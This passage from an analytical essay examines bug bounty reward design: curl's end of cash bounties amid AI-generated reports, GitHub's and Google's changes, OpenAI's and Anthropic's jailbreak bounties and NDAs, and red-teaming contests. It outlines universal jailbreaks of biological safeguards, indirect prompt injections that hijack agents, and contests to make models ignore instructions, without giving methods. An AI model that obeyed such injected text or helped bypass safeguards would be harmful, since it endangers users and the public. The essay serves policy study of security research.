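AI tools were getting much better at finding flaws during the same months, and they had begun to improve while curl still paid rewards. According to *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Junk reports also kept coming. A week later, Stenberg counted twelve HackerOne reports in seven days, none of them confirmed, alongside a stream of good reports that arrived partly by email.

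The project's own use of AI supports this. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg wrote that several AI scanners had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and that they were significantly better than any older kind of code analyser. Outsiders could use similar tools, and by late 2026 every report that reached curl showed signs of AI.

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, measured the change across 101 open-source projects. They used AI models to classify 120,918 bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026, and had people check the cases where the models disagreed. Among reports that involved AI and received a verdict, the share that maintainers accepted as valid rose by 4.89 percentage points a quarter. (Maintainers are the people who look after a project's code.)

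That trend would add almost 15 points over the three quarters between curl's low point in July 2025 and its recovery in April 2026. curl's confirmed rate rose by 10 or 11 points, so the general improvement in AI reports was large enough to account for the whole recovery. This comparison of sizes doesn't show that it did, because most of the reports Liu and colleagues studied concern ordinary bugs, for which projects rarely pay anyone.

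Stenberg also asked on Mastodon whether other projects had noticed the same rise in good reports. People from more than twenty projects, including Firefox, Django, the Linux kernel and Wireshark, said they had. The poll was informal and did not separate projects that paid for reports from those that didn't. Many of these projects have no bounty, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has long paid for reports of security flaws, so the rise was not confined to unpaid programmes.

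The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund on HackerOne that paid for reports of flaws in open-source software, had a similar experience before it paused payouts in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that findings had outgrown open-source projects' capacity to fix them. Node.js, a widely used platform for running web applications, had relied on the fund. It kept accepting reports but stopped paying for them.

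There is some evidence on the other side. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and that most were false or of low quality. Bugcrowd's hunters also had access to better AI tools, yet junk reports surged there, where clients often pay hunters, in the same month that they disappeared at curl.

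It's plausible that better tools produced most of the new valid findings, and that the lack of a reward kept away people who would have sent anything for a chance of payment. Both effects would raise the confirmed rate, and curl's figures can't separate them. The end of the bounty also drew weeks of media coverage, much of it about AI slop, and some people may have stopped sending slop to curl because they had heard how unwelcome it was.

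### Why people still report to curl without pay

curl used to give a bundle of cash and credit, and now gives credit alone. Some skilled professionals may have left, as Stenberg expected, but the total number of valid reports did not suffer.

The most likely reason is that finding flaws now takes much less work. Someone who once needed weeks of expert work to find a vulnerability in curl may now need only an evening and an AI subscription, and public credit can be enough reward for an evening's work even if it would not be for several weeks'. Companies that sell AI scanners also get advertising when they find a flaw in famous software. If this is right, curl's experience is a poor guide to work that is still slow and difficult.

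Credit can matter a lot to some reporters. Confirmed vulnerabilities get a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. In December 2025, while the bounty still existed, one reporter sent curl a minor bug, which curl decided did not deserve a CVE. The reporter appealed in February 2026 to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes, and continued the appeal for months after there was no money to win. Stenberg recounts that the case ended on 24 June, when MITRE sided with curl.

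This suggests that non-cash rewards need rules as firm as those for cash. Bug hunters are likely to appeal if a programme gives credit sparingly, but giving it generously to avoid arguments would create work for security teams around the world, who have to check and update their software for each new CVE.

### Too many good reports

Removing cash rewards did not reduce curl's workload. In April 2026, a report was arriving every 20 hours on average (*Daniel's week*, 18 April 2026), or about 8.4 a week, up from two a week in the first half of 2025. If each report still took 1.5 to 12 hours of the team's time, the weekly total roughly quadrupled, from 3–24 hours to 13–100 hours, even though triage hours per valid finding fell by about two-thirds.

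The time the team spends on each report may also have changed. AI-written reports are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long, and AI tools are still bad at telling an ordinary bug from a vulnerability. But more reports now include a reproducer, a short program that triggers the flaw. Valid reports also create extra work, because someone has to fix the flaw and write a public notice about it, and few reporters help with this.

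On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg. The project then refused all vulnerability reports for all of July so that the team could rest. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Reports then returned in large numbers, and the 14 October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell into those two categories. These reports are now public immediately, whether or not the reporters want that, which gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

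curl has also become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. In November, it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner in one batch. The team confirmed five (11%), classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. The stricter standard partly explains the low rate. A fall in curl's confirmed rate in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that reports had got worse. The rate's recovery in spring 2026 is also weak evidence about the effect of cash rewards.

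### Merchandise for low-risk findings at GitHub

GitHub had the same problem with report volume but kept paying bounties. In May 2026, GitHub's *Raising the bar* announced stricter rules for everyone. If a report shows no significant security risk but still leads GitHub to change its code or documentation, the researcher now gets merchandise instead of a bounty.

When GitHub first opened a shop for its researchers, they earned points towards T-shirts, sweatshirts and stickers on top of their cash. So the new rule added no reward they couldn't already get, and it took away the money for one kind of finding.

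GitHub was open about wanting fewer low-risk reports so that researchers would spend their time on serious flaws. Merchandise suits that purpose because hunters value it so little, as the survey by Akgul and colleagues found. A programme that wanted to attract reports would need a non-cash reward that people would work for. If low-risk reports to GitHub have fallen since May, that is weak evidence of how such a reward would perform.

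GitHub's stricter rules may matter more than the T-shirts. Researchers can still use AI, but they must now include a working demonstration of the attack and check any tool's output before submitting it. Liu and colleagues' results support this approach. They compared reports within the same project and quarter, and found that the odds of a report being valid were 2.25 times as high when the reporter had used AI to reproduce the bug, and 1.42 times as high when AI had helped to diagnose it. Using AI to write the report made no significant difference.

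However, a reproducer does not in itself prove that a bug is real, and maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.1% of others. Liu and colleagues also tested their own advice, which was to reproduce each bug, verify what the AI claimed about it and have a person take responsibility for the report. They submitted 53 bugs that AI had discovered, of which maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not yet decided on the rest. Ordinary reporters would probably do less well than these researchers, who were careful and knew what maintainers wanted, but the result suggests that a programme can get better reports by asking for better evidence, without changing the reward.

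### GitHub's two levels of pay

GitHub made a larger change on 27 July 2026. It lowered payouts in its public programme and set up a permanent, invitation-only "VIP" programme with much higher payouts. The new amounts come from GitHub, and the earlier ranges come from TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

| Severity | Before July 2026 | Public programme | VIP programme |
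|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 to $1,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 to $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 to $20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 to $30,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public programme now pays the bottom of each old range, except for low-severity flaws, where pay fell further. VIP researchers get the top of each old range, or more for medium-severity flaws. They also get faster replies and a closer relationship with GitHub's security engineers.

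A researcher qualifies by meeting one of four conditions. The right-hand column shows what they would earn at public rates while doing so.

| Condition | Earnings on the way |
|---|---|
| One critical finding | $10,000 |
| Two high findings | $10,000 |
| Four medium findings | $8,000 |
| Seven low findings | $1,750 |

The old conditions were usually harder to meet. In 2023, GitHub required total earnings of at least $20,000 and at least two reports in the previous two years. In return, it offered access to unreleased features, contact with the engineers building them, and exclusive merchandise.

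GitHub also limited how many reports unproven researchers can send. HackerOne calculates a "signal" score from how a person's past reports turned out, and anyone below GitHub's threshold gets up to four submissions to establish a record. This limit protects reviewers from mass submissions more directly than lower pay does, because someone who sends a hundred careless reports may hardly care whether an accepted one earns $250 or $500.

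None of this lets researchers choose their rewards. GitHub assigns each researcher to a level based on past findings, and everyone in the VIP programme gets the same bundle of more cash, quicker replies and better contact. Researchers can't accept public rates in exchange for access to engineers, or give up that access for more money. In that respect, they are like the group in India whose walking targets were based on their earlier steps.

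Rewards that depend on past results can encourage people to delay serious reports. Suppose a newcomer has found one critical flaw and seven low ones. If they report the critical flaw first, they earn $10,000 for it. GitHub then invites them to the VIP programme, where they earn $1,000 for each low flaw, for a total of $17,000. If they report the low flaws first, they earn $1,750 for all seven at public rates and then at least $30,000 for the critical flaw at VIP rates, for a total of at least $31,750. The newcomer therefore earns at least $14,750 more by reporting the critical flaw last, which leaves GitHub exposed to it for longer.

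Waiting is less attractive because someone else might report the critical flaw first, and GitHub can pay discretionary bonuses. The incentive to wait also arises only on the easiest route into the programme, which requires seven low-severity flaws. A researcher with four medium-severity flaws instead would earn $40,000 by reporting the critical flaw first and $38,000 by reporting it last. GitHub could remove most of the incentive by dropping the route through low-severity findings, or by paying VIP rates for the report that earns the invitation.

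GitHub appears to have published no figures on the number or quality of reports since either change. Its public payout for a high-severity flaw is now 60% below the middle of the old range. If the elasticity of about 0.2 suggested by studies of Google and HackerOne also holds for cuts, GitHub might lose roughly 12% of such reports from people outside the VIP programme.

That loss would be small compared with the savings, but it might include some of the most valuable hunters. Google's gains in 2024 came partly from productive newcomers, and GitHub pays newcomers the least until they have proved themselves. A talented hunter could reasonably choose a company that pays newcomers and regulars equally well instead.

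Even good figures from GitHub would be hard to interpret, because within three months it changed its standard of proof, its reward for low-risk findings, its payouts and its limits on newcomers. VIP researchers will also send better reports than the public whatever they are paid, since GitHub picked them for the quality of their past reports.

### Google's open-source freeze

Google responded to similar reports by closing part of a programme that had, since August 2022, paid between $100 and $31,337 for flaws connected with its open-source software, such as the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company's explanation that it had seen a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google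 had already told people in the spring not to send the programme AI-generated reports.

During the freeze, Google still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the software) and will process every report it received before October, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

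By October, curl had received almost no slop for half a year, while a paying programme for similar software was receiving mostly invalid reports. Like Bugcrowd's experience in March, this fits the idea that cash rewards attract low-quality reports. However, Google has not published the share of its reports that were confirmed, and its name alone may attract automated submissions that a smaller project would not receive.

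curl gave up the reward and kept accepting reports, whereas Google kept its rewards elsewhere and gave up the reports, including any valid ones among them. It has pointed researchers towards its other bounties and its Patch Rewards Program, which pays people for improving the security of open-source code. Paying for fixes puts the money where curl's maintainers are shortest of help, and it asks contributors for something that a careless AI-written report doesn't contain.

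## What OpenAI and Anthropic offer, and what they ask in return

OpenAI and Anthropic were raising their cash rewards while curl and GitHub were cutting theirs. Both companies take reports of ordinary security flaws from the public but keep their search for biological jailbreaks private. In the private programmes, vetted researchers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across many prohibited questions. They must first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to publish what they find.

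The table lists the terms of six programmes. OpenAI (2026) announced the current biology reward in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) details the NDA from an earlier round. OpenAI (2026) launched its safety programme in March, and Tom Quinn of the news site Digit reported the top payment. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the security bounties as they stood in November, and OpenAI (2025) explains credit and publication for security flaws. The Anthropic rows draw on the company's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and its security policy on HackerOne, both as of May 2026, and on its post inviting reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in its model Fable 5.

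| Programme | Cash | Access | Credit | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks (private) | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, smaller discretionary awards for partial success | None mentioned | None mentioned | Forbidden by NDA |
| OpenAI, safety (public) | Up to $7,500 | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated |
| OpenAI, security (public) | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses | None mentioned | On request | After a fix, on an agreed timetable |
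| Anthropic, biology jailbreaks (private) | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | Free use of a test version of the latest model | May say they were selected | Forbidden by NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, security (public) | Range not stated, $100 for some minor findings | None mentioned | With the researcher's permission | After Anthropic confirms the flaw in writing |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not stated |

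None of these programmes lets researchers choose between cash and non-cash rewards. The security programmes give cash, public credit and permission to publish later. Researchers can decline the credit at either company, but they get no extra money for doing so. In the private programmes, the company sets a cash reward and requires confidentiality.

It is unclear whether Anthropic pays for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. The company asked researchers to submit them "for our review" without mentioning money, and Quartz (2026) described the programme the same way.

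### Rewards for joining and rewards for results

Anthropic's maximum payment for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in 2024 (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*) to $25,000 in 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and had reached $35,000 by May 2026. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, participants also got early access to unreleased safeguards. They now get free use of a model with the same safeguards as the public version, and only occasionally test unreleased ones. Because the cash, the access and the safeguards all changed, comparing the rounds would not show which reward mattered more to participants.

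Early access to an unreleased system is also an awkward alternative to cash, because participants need it to do their testing. To let them choose between the two, a company would have to offer further access after a successful report, such as early use of its next model.

Permission to use Fable 5 for hacking, red-teaming and bug bounty work might appeal even to professional bug hunters. Anthropic designed the model's safeguards to block these uses until it has better ways to limit them to people it trusts. Access without those blocks could help hunters earn bounties from other companies, and they couldn't simply buy it. Anthropic would still have to vet anyone who chose this reward, because good reports are better evidence of skill than of good intentions.

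Participants in Anthropic's biology programme get the access and the credit when they join, and only the cash depends on their results. They may tell people that Anthropic selected them, but they can't disclose any jailbreak they find without permission. Someone who finds three universal jailbreaks can therefore make the same public claim as someone who never submits a report.

Anthropic could also make the credit depend on results by letting participants who find a universal jailbreak say so publicly without revealing how they did it. This would give employers useful information about the researcher, while attackers would learn only that someone had succeeded. The announcement might embarrass Anthropic, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the danger of revealing the method.

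### Paying directly for better reports

Of the six programmes, only OpenAI's security bounty advertises extra money for high-quality reports. According to Pogorelec, such a report can earn a multiple of the base bounty. OpenAI particularly values a reliable proof of concept (a working demonstration of the flaw) because it helps engineers isolate the bug, see when an attacker could exploit it and understand the damage.

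Anthropic's security programme requires a working proof of concept, which lets reviewers quickly reject reports that lack one. A programme could also offer a bonus, which gives someone who has already found a real flaw a reason to document it well.

For attacks in which hidden text from a third party takes over a user's AI agent, OpenAI's public safety programme requires the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. If attempts are independent, a reviewer who makes five attempts has a 97% chance of seeing an attack that works half the time succeed at least once. For an attack that works 10% of the time, the chance is only 41%, so the reviewer could easily reject a real flaw or spend far longer confirming it.

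The safety and security programmes pay very different maximum amounts, but contributors can't simply choose the better-paid one, because OpenAI's teams may move a report between the two depending on the kind of flaw it describes.

The security bounty also has five loyalty tiers, with larger bonuses at higher tiers. Like GitHub's VIP programme, these could tempt hunters to delay serious reports. If the next tier added 10% to every bounty, a hunter with a flaw worth $30,000 could gain $3,000 by first reporting enough minor flaws to move up. But waiting would lose money on average if there was more than about a 9% chance that someone else would report the serious flaw first (3,000 ÷ 33,000). The temptation is therefore probably weaker than at GitHub, where moving up a level can triple the payment.

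When OpenAI raised its bounties, it also applied the new rates to reports it had not yet paid for and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. If hunters expect OpenAI to do the same next time, they will have less reason to hold back a report while they wait for bounties to rise. The extra payments could not improve reports already written.

The midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. If average payments also quadrupled (a 300% rise) and OpenAI's hunters responded as Google's did (an elasticity of 0.21), OpenAI would receive about 63% more confirmed bugs. OpenAI introduced the quality multiplier and loyalty tiers at the same time as the larger bounties, so if good reports increased, the increase alone would not show which of the three had caused it.

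### Credits, grants and research access

Both companies have offered rewards outside these programmes, but not as alternatives to a bounty. In 2025, OpenAI introduced small grants of API credits, which pay for using its models through software, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. The grants were for research proposals, so a hunter could not take them in place of cash for a finished report. They were part of a competitive cybersecurity grant scheme that had funded 28 projects from more than a thousand applications, according to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

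Some AI companies also choose researchers to receive deeper access to released models, sometimes with subsidised credits. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) criticises these schemes because applicants often hear nothing back and knowing someone at the company seems to help.

A company might also thank red-teamers by name in a system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. That would add credit to the bundle of rewards, but the credit would be part of a menu only if red-teamers had to give something up to get it.

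OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules contain the closest thing to an exception. OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks but said it might, in very limited cases, reward academic research on model safety, and it invited researchers to send in their papers. In principle, a researcher could be paid for work they also published, though OpenAI chose whom to reward.

### Why cash or credit is a poor choice to offer

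Making contributors choose between cash and credit saves a company money only by withholding credit, which would cost it very little to give.

Suppose three hunters each find a flaw, and they value public credit at $100, $300 and $1,500. The table shows what each reward scheme would be worth to each hunter.

| Offer | Hunter who values credit at $100 | Hunter who values credit at $300 | Hunter who values credit at $1,500 | Total value to hunters | Cash paid |
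|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and credit | $1,100 | $1,300 | $2,500 | $4,900 | $3,000 |
| Choice of $1,000 or credit | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 | $2,000 |
| $667 and credit | $767 | $967 | $2,167 | $3,900 | $2,000 |

Replacing the $1,000 bundle with a choice saves the company $1,000 but costs the hunters $1,400. The company could save the same amount by giving everyone credit and a smaller bounty, which would leave the hunters $400 better off in total than the choice would.

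The argument for the bundle isn't conclusive, because the two hunters who care least about credit would be better off with the choice than with the smaller bundle. If they are the professionals who find the most serious flaws, the company might reasonably want to avoid cutting their cash. It could then keep their bounties at $1,000, give everyone credit, and offer the other hunter a choice between cash and something more expensive than credit, such as extra access.

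Secrecy limits how much credit a bundle can include. OpenAI promises to name reporters, if they ask, in any security notice it publishes about their flaw. But it generally doesn't give flaws on its own servers a CVE, the public catalogue entry that some reporters to curl badly wanted. Users don't need to install anything when OpenAI fixes such a flaw, so there may be no notice naming the finder.

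### Paying more for silence

Because contributors can't both publish a finding and keep it secret, a program could let them choose between more cash for staying silent and less cash with the right to publish after a delay. There is little reason to offer this choice for ordinary security flaws, because OpenAI and Anthropic already allow publication alongside cash and credit. It would make more sense for biological jailbreaks, where researchers currently have to give up publication to take part.

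Suppose a lab pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and requires permanent silence. A researcher who dislikes these terms can test the public version of the model without joining the programme, then publish immediately for no payment. Now suppose the lab also offers a choice of $30,000 and the right to publish after an agreed delay. Assume that researchers succeed equally often inside and outside the programme and don't mind waiting to publish.

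| What publishing is worth to the researcher | If the lab offers only $50,000 with silence | If the lab adds $30,000 with delayed publication |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Joins and stays silent | Joins and stays silent |
| $30,000 | Joins and stays silent | Joins and publishes later |
| $60,000 | Stays out and publishes at once | Joins and publishes later |

The new option brings in the researcher who most wants to publish, so the lab hears about that jailbreak before attackers do. But the lab also loses the NDA that the researcher who values publication at $30,000 would have accepted. That researcher now prefers to be paid and publish, which is worth $60,000 to them in total.

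The lab can largely avoid this loss by paying less to researchers who choose to publish. If it pays them $5,000 instead of $30,000, the researcher who values publication at $30,000 takes the $50,000 and stays silent, because publishing would be worth only $35,000 in total. The researcher who values publication at $60,000 still joins, because publication and the payment are together worth $65,000 to them.

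Let S be the payment for silence, P the payment with delayed publication, V the value to the researcher of publishing at once, and d the value they lose by waiting. The researcher prefers silence to delayed publication when S > P + V − d, and prefers delayed publication to staying outside the programme when P > d. The lab therefore only needs to set P slightly above d. That payment could be fairly small, although a long delay might make d large for someone who needs a paper before applying for a job.

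These calculations assume that the lab pays everyone who succeeds. In April 2026, OpenAI promised its full reward of $25,000 only to the first person who found a universal jailbreak, but the NDA applied to everyone. Someone who found another one a week later could have missed out on the $25,000 and still been barred from publishing.

This kind of race makes the reward less attractive than it looks. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, and a 50% chance that someone else will find one first. A $50,000 prize is then worth $2,500 to them on average. If publishing the jailbreak would be worth $30,000 to them, the freedom to publish is worth $3,000 on average, so they are better off outside the programme. Letting researchers who lose the race publish after a delay would give them something for their work without raising the cash reward.

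It is uncertain how many contributors would take a publication option. The hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues gave little weight to whether a programme allowed publication, but they were conventional bug hunters. Academics who study AI models may care much more. The option would mainly change who takes part, so offering it only to a programme's existing members could make it look less useful than it is.

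The chance to publish might also improve the reports. Someone who intends to publish has to test carefully and write up the results so that others can follow them, which would also help the report's reviewers. No published study has tested this with jailbreak reports.

Paying researchers extra to stay silent could also put them off. In Li and colleagues' experiment in Hong Kong, students did less work when they had to choose between keeping their pay and sharing it with a charity, perhaps because taking the cash made them look selfish. Similarly, a researcher might feel worse about accepting $50,000 to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw if they had turned down a chance to warn people than if the NDA had been mandatory.

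The lab would have to set both payments in advance. If a researcher who has already found a jailbreak asks for more money not to publish it, the request starts to resemble blackmail. Anthropic's security policy already forbids researchers from demanding payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw, and anyone who does so loses the company's promise of legal protection.

### The case for secrecy

The labs have good reasons to treat biological jailbreaks differently from ordinary bugs. By the time a researcher publishes a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker has usually released a fix that users can install. Jailbreaks may be much harder to fix. Anthropic warns that some could exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". OpenAI similarly said in 2024 that model safety problems are often not separate bugs that it can fix directly. If a jailbreak still works after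 90 days, publishing it then would give attackers a working method.

Users can't do much to protect themselves from someone else's jailbreak, because the model runs on the company's servers. For ordinary vulnerabilities, Anthropic cites the security community's view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. This is less likely to be true of a jailbreak that only one company can block.

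The possible harm is also greater. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats across many questions, so a single published method could expose many dangerous answers. Nobody could withdraw the method once people had copied it.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives a jailbreak a higher score the more it helps an attacker, the more tasks it works on, the easier it is to use and the easier it is to obtain. On the last measure, a public method gets the maximum score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This is a sensible way to measure danger but would be a bad basis for rewards, because a reporter could increase the payment by posting the jailbreak online. If Anthropic pays for these reports, it should leave that measure out when it sets the amount.

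These arguments justify keeping methods secret, but the NDAs cover much more. Without Anthropic's permission, participants can't discuss the models, the safeguards, jailbreaks the company has already fixed or almost anything else about the programme. A researcher who spends 200 hours failing to break the safeguards can't publish that result either, though it would be useful evidence that the safeguards work, and a brief account need not help an attacker.

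Secrecy can also leave other companies exposed, because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nine allowed some form of public disclosure and eight had arrangements for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers made reports public or shared them with competitors.

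Anthropic lets researchers who find ordinary security flaws report similar problems to other organisations. It could let participants in the biology programme do the same if the other companies keep the report confidential. That would help protect other models without revealing the method to the public.

Longpre and colleagues have built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that could make this easier. It lets a researcher write one report and send it to several developers and coordinating bodies. They consulted 49 experts while developing it, and security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more or better reports. But they found that many AI researchers did not know how to report flaws to OpenAI or Anthropic. This suggests that clearer instructions might achieve more than a choice of rewards, since people can't respond to a reward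 they have never heard of.

### The case for disclosure and legal protection

In their 2024 proposal, Longpre and colleagues argue that AI companies' rules discourage honest safety research as well as misuse. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. The lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars.

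This fear can affect reports even when nobody sues. According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers share their findings only with close contacts, delay publication or choose milder problems to study. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it can't show how common this is. They also note that their sample leaves out people who were too worried to do the research at all.

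They ask companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits by the company if they acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, or at least give researchers a transparent way to appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would break the law.

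Longpre and colleagues disagree with the labs mainly about whether confidentiality should end and who should decide. They are not asking for the right to publish dangerous methods immediately.

A lab could object that malicious users would pretend to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for account bans, because a court can examine someone's conduct months later, while a company has to decide immediately whether to block a person who is asking how to make a biological weapon. For accounts, they suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That is more practical, but it could exclude people without the right connections, which is one of the problems the proposal is meant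 to solve.

Companies have since made some progress. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour builds on a policy under which the US Department of Justice stopped seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research. But a company's promise not to sue can't prevent a criminal prosecution, and it can be conditional. In its May 2026 security policy, Anthropic still reserves the right to decide whether a researcher has acted in good faith, a practice that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier.

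Legal protection, like credit, works better as something every contributor gets than as an option on a reward menu. It is valuable to researchers and fairly cheap for a company to provide, but if it were optional, anyone who chose cash instead would have to work without it. Cautious researchers might then avoid the programme, and they are the people a company should most want handling dangerous material.

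### What researchers could safely publish

For biological jailbreaks, even delayed publication of the full method may be too dangerous. A lab could instead let researchers choose between full payment for complete silence and a smaller payment with the right to publish a limited account. In that account, they could disclose that the safeguards failed, how much work the jailbreak took and how serious the result was, but not the method or the model's answers.

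Researchers would need to know in advance what they could publish. If the lab could remove anything, they might reasonably assume it would remove whatever made it look bad, and treat the option as worthless. An independent organisation could settle disputes, perhaps one of the universities or non-profits that Longpre and colleagues would like to see vetting researchers.

A limited account would also be worth less to a researcher than a full paper, because other scientists could not check the method. In the earlier example, the researcher who valued publication at $60,000 might value a limited account at only $10,000. With a $5,000 payment, the option would be worth $15,000, and they would still prefer to stay outside and publish everything. To bring them in, the lab would have to pay more than $50,000 on top of the limited account, which is as much as it pays for silence. The menu would attract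 only researchers who did not want to publish the full method or thought it irresponsible to do so.

Asking contributors about publication when they submit a report would still be useful. Organisations that handle flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a researcher has published a flaw or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must respond. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only two asked for this information, Google's and the one run by CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities.

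## How red-teaming contests mix prizes, rank and recognition

Red-teaming contests offer a wider mix of rewards than OpenAI's and Anthropic's own bounty programmes. Besides cash, contestants have competed for leaderboard places, job interviews, graphics cards, textbooks and, in one case, authorship of a research paper. The contests also reward different things, and contestants seem to adjust their work to match.

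### HackAPrompt, DEF CON and the Gray Swan Arena

HackAPrompt was a 2023 contest in which people tried to make language models ignore their instructions and produce a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Academic researchers ran it with company sponsors. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The winning team received $5,000 in cash, $7,000 in sponsors' credits, and a hat. Smaller cash prizes went to the next four teams and to the best entry against one model. The listed cash prizes add up to $16,500, so credits and goods apparently made up more than half of the advertised $37,500 prize pool.

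DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, hosted generative red-teaming events in 2023 and 2024. Three non-profit groups organised the first, with backing from the White House and technology companies. Its winners were offered an Nvidia graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The second paid cash for reports of flaws in one system built by the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judges coped.

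Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests on a platform called the Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses one from spring 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a smaller contest from late 2025, which tested whether text planted in a document or web page could take over an AI agent without the user noticing.

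| Contest | Rewards | Participants | Entries | Share judged successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | $37,500 in cash, credits and goods | Over 2,800 | 41,596 submissions | 83% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Graphics card for winners | 2,244 | Over 17,000 conversations | |
| DEF CON, 2024 | $7,400 paid, from a fund of $10,000 | 495 | 200 reports | Judges returned most at the first check |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | $171,800 and job interviews | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | 3.4% |
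| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 | 464 | 67,634 submissions | 13% |

Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* gives the participant count for DEF CON in 2023, and OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* gives the number of conversations.

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). The contest ended in early November, and Gray Swan does not appear to have published the number of participants or successes yet.

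The success rates in the table are not comparable. HackAPrompt's contestants could test prompts in a practice area before submitting them, and only 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts they tested there worked. Its 83% success rate for submissions is high mostly because people submitted prompts they already knew had worked. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, 13% of submissions succeeded but only 3% of all attempts did. A bounty programme might similarly raise the share of its reports that are confirmed by giving researchers a good way to test their findings first, without changing the reward.

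Contests can also handle far more failed attempts than a bounty programme can. HackAPrompt's software checked for the right phrase, and Gray Swan used automated judges, with people handling appeals in the 2025 contest. At DEF CON in 2024, a panel had to read every report, and 200 submissions in two days were a heavy load.

However, an attack that is automatically judged successful may not work reliably. Contestants were paid for attacks that had succeeded once. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of these attacks on the same models, many failed, although at least half worked again on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

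### Prizes for being first, for every success and for rank

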